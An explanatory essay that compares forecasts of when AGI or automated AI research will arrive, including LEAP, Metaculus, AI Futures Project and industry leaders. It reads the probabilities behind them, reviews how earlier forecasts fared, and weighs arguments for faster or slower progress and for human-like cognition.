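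The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when AI research will be automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

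Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closer to forecasting when AI will match human thought. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. He proposes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The cutoff would prevent the system from repeating an answer it had read, but the system could still succeed by a route Einstein never took, so the test measures only whether it matches human performance.

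The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions with more concrete tests. In the first, a "weakly general" AI must pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore an old video game. The stricter question requires an AI to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, among other things. The Turing tests check for human-like behaviour, but a machine can pass one by hiding its differences from people.

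None of these forecasts gives a date for a full behavioural match or a process match. They also don't predict when an alien intelligence would appear, because a system that outperformed every expert using methods the experts could learn would meet even the most demanding of these definitions.

### Reading the probabilities

LEAP's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. It is easy to read this as an even chance by 2050, but the date applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century:

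chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the probability reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.

AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists, so each forecaster has to predict colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An earlier LEAP question of this kind asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the typical answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23 per cent of the panel to misjudge it, would also have answered 23. The institute corrected its report after critics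 pointed out the error.

Other forecasts depend on conditions that headlines tend to omit. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. If they gave an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and there were a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 42 per cent.

A single date also does not show how unsure forecasters are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points from the distribution, such as a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

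The table also includes three claims from the industry. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts the prediction that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made at Davos in January 2025.

| Forecaster | What would happen | Date | Probability or condition |
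|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 50% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | About 40% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes four tests | August 2028 | Median forecast |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes the stricter tests | October 2032 | Median forecast |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |
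| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65%, on the same condition |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | None given |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
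| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | None given |

The earliest and latest dates refer to different milestones, so they do not necessarily conflict. A company could automate its AI research in 2027 while lawyers, accountants and architects still outperformed AI on a fifth of their work, in which case LEAP's definition would not yet be met.

### Interests and access

Amodei and Hassabis run companies that benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. In December 2025 he estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away. He changed his estimate to around 2030 in May 2026, and to 2028 or 2029 in October. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause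 or slow frontier development, and an early date makes their case more urgent.

People with a large stake in AI may also have the best information about it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would cause explosive growth in its own capabilities. Company researchers may see unreleased models that academics can't, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join those companies.

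Large surveys don't remove this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. The latest AI Impacts survey may also have missed many of the people working on the newest models, because leading companies now publish less in the venues it sampled from. Only 10 per cent of those invited responded. These biases could push the forecast date in opposite directions, so nobody knows their net effect.

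### How earlier forecasts fared

Surveys don't quite fit the common joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Most people in a 1972 poll thought it would take at least 50 years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that put even odds on human-level AI arriving by around 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts surveys then gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the small changes mean little, but researchers clearly moved their estimates earlier after 2022.

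It will take decades to check most of these dates. Short-term forecasts are easier to score, and in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many of them, including his own, with what happened. The table combines some of his examples with LEAP's.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
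| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts: time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

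Todd's forecast for the programming test was less cautious than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14 per cent for the test's hard problems in 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. When LEAP began asking on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR added a model with more than twice that horizon.

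Forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

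Todd traces many of his mistakes to forecasting something halfway between the old trend in progress and the faster one that began in 2024. This was a reasonable choice, but the faster trend continued.

Company leaders did better in Todd's comparison. They were somewhat too optimistic, but events they expected within six months typically happened within six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also did well, as events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in its scenario. But in late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That did not happen under any definition of intelligence that includes lasting memory. Benaich judged two of his ten predictions from 2025 correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

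Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, which matters for AGI forecasts because LEAP's definition of AGI concerns whole occupations. Someone who expected low benchmark scores and little economic change was wrong only about the scores, and that doesn't show that their date for AGI is wrong by as much. Still, after these errors, experts' predictions that a test will stay difficult for AI for years deserve little weight.

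### Why it might happen soon

The simplest argument for an early date is that current trends will continue. The forecasts of LEAP's experts, however, implied a sharp slowdown. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every seven months or faster, but the experts expected an 80 per cent time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, which is little more than one doubling in three or four years. Superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

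The more dramatic argument is that AI will speed up its own development. Suppose a goal needs 24 months of research at the old pace. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, the work takes about 14 months. If that speed also doubles every six months as better AI does more of the research, the work takes about eight. The second calculation assumes that problems don't get harder as fast as the researchers improve, which is the main point in dispute.

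The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland and colleagues' reading of a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a larger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which more productive employees don't increase.

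They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent improvements in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027. Staff members' reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to versions that match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

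The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on companies' reports about themselves. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If the speed-up were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

The main model had also failed to predict the 1.7 figure. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues take this as a reason to change the model, but it is also a reason to check the estimate, since a surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

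### Why it might take longer

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do at work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where models complete much shorter tasks than the trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

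This is better evidence about ordinary work than a benchmark score. It could still understate progress, because employees may give a better model messier tasks of the same length. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company behind METR's estimate of faster progress. Both findings could be true if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks well. Comparable internal data from all three companies would help resolve the difference.

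Progress may also be slower on tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, such as choosing research questions. If research taste improves only as fast as people find out which choices paid off, people could still limit the pace of research even when AI does all the programming. This obstacle will be short-lived if taste instead comes with general ability, as Lifland and colleagues assume in their extrapolation.

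Rising costs could also slow progress. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $1 billion run today would be followed in five years by one costing about $80 billion. Few companies could pay that for long. But revenue has also grown faster than most people forecast, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so rising costs are a stronger reason to expect an eventual slowdown than one in 2027.

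Finally, current methods may lack something essential. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, and Karpathy gave similar reasons for expecting a decade of work. Hassabis still expects AGI within three years, so the two differ mainly over how long these problems will take to solve. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought current methods were enough. Forecasters can't predict the date of a breakthrough by extrapolating a trend.

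### Forecasting human-likeness

To forecast when models will match human behaviour, researchers would need a measure they could apply to each new generation of models. CogGym, the collection of 258 psychology experiments, is one such measure. On text, the best model R² is 0.59, against a human ceiling of 0.93.

Newer models may not close the gap. Wu and colleagues found that among open-weight models of the same size, R² on text rose by only 0.010 per year of release. At that rate the gap would take 34 years to close. But the estimate was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and it implies a plausible range of about −0.03 to +0.05 a year, so the gap could close in seven years or never. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.48 and the later Llama 3.3 scored 0.46, both with 70 billion weights.

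Larger models fit people better, and Wu and colleagues extend that trend on a chart, but they don't state the size at which a model would reach the human ceiling. Such an estimate would be unreliable. Between the Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion weights, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49. If every further fourfold increase in size added 0.14, a model with a little over 2 trillion weights would score 0.91. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 already has about a trillion weights and scored 0.48, slightly less than the Qwen model with 35 billion.

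The forecast would also depend on what developers want. They have had little commercial reason to make a model misjudge a cloth-covered bicycle as often as people do, or vary its answers as a crowd would, though a company selling simulated survey respondents might. A clear question would be whether any model released before 2030 will reach an R² of 0.80 on text experiments published after its training ends, so that it could not succeed by memorising results.

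Researchers don't yet have a score they could extrapolate to forecast when models will think in the same steps as people, because they can't trace a person's steps in the way they trace a model's. The strongest evidence for a forecast of alien intelligence would be a method that specialists could not learn after years of study, so even if a model produced one in 2028, nobody could confirm the forecast until some time in the 2030s.
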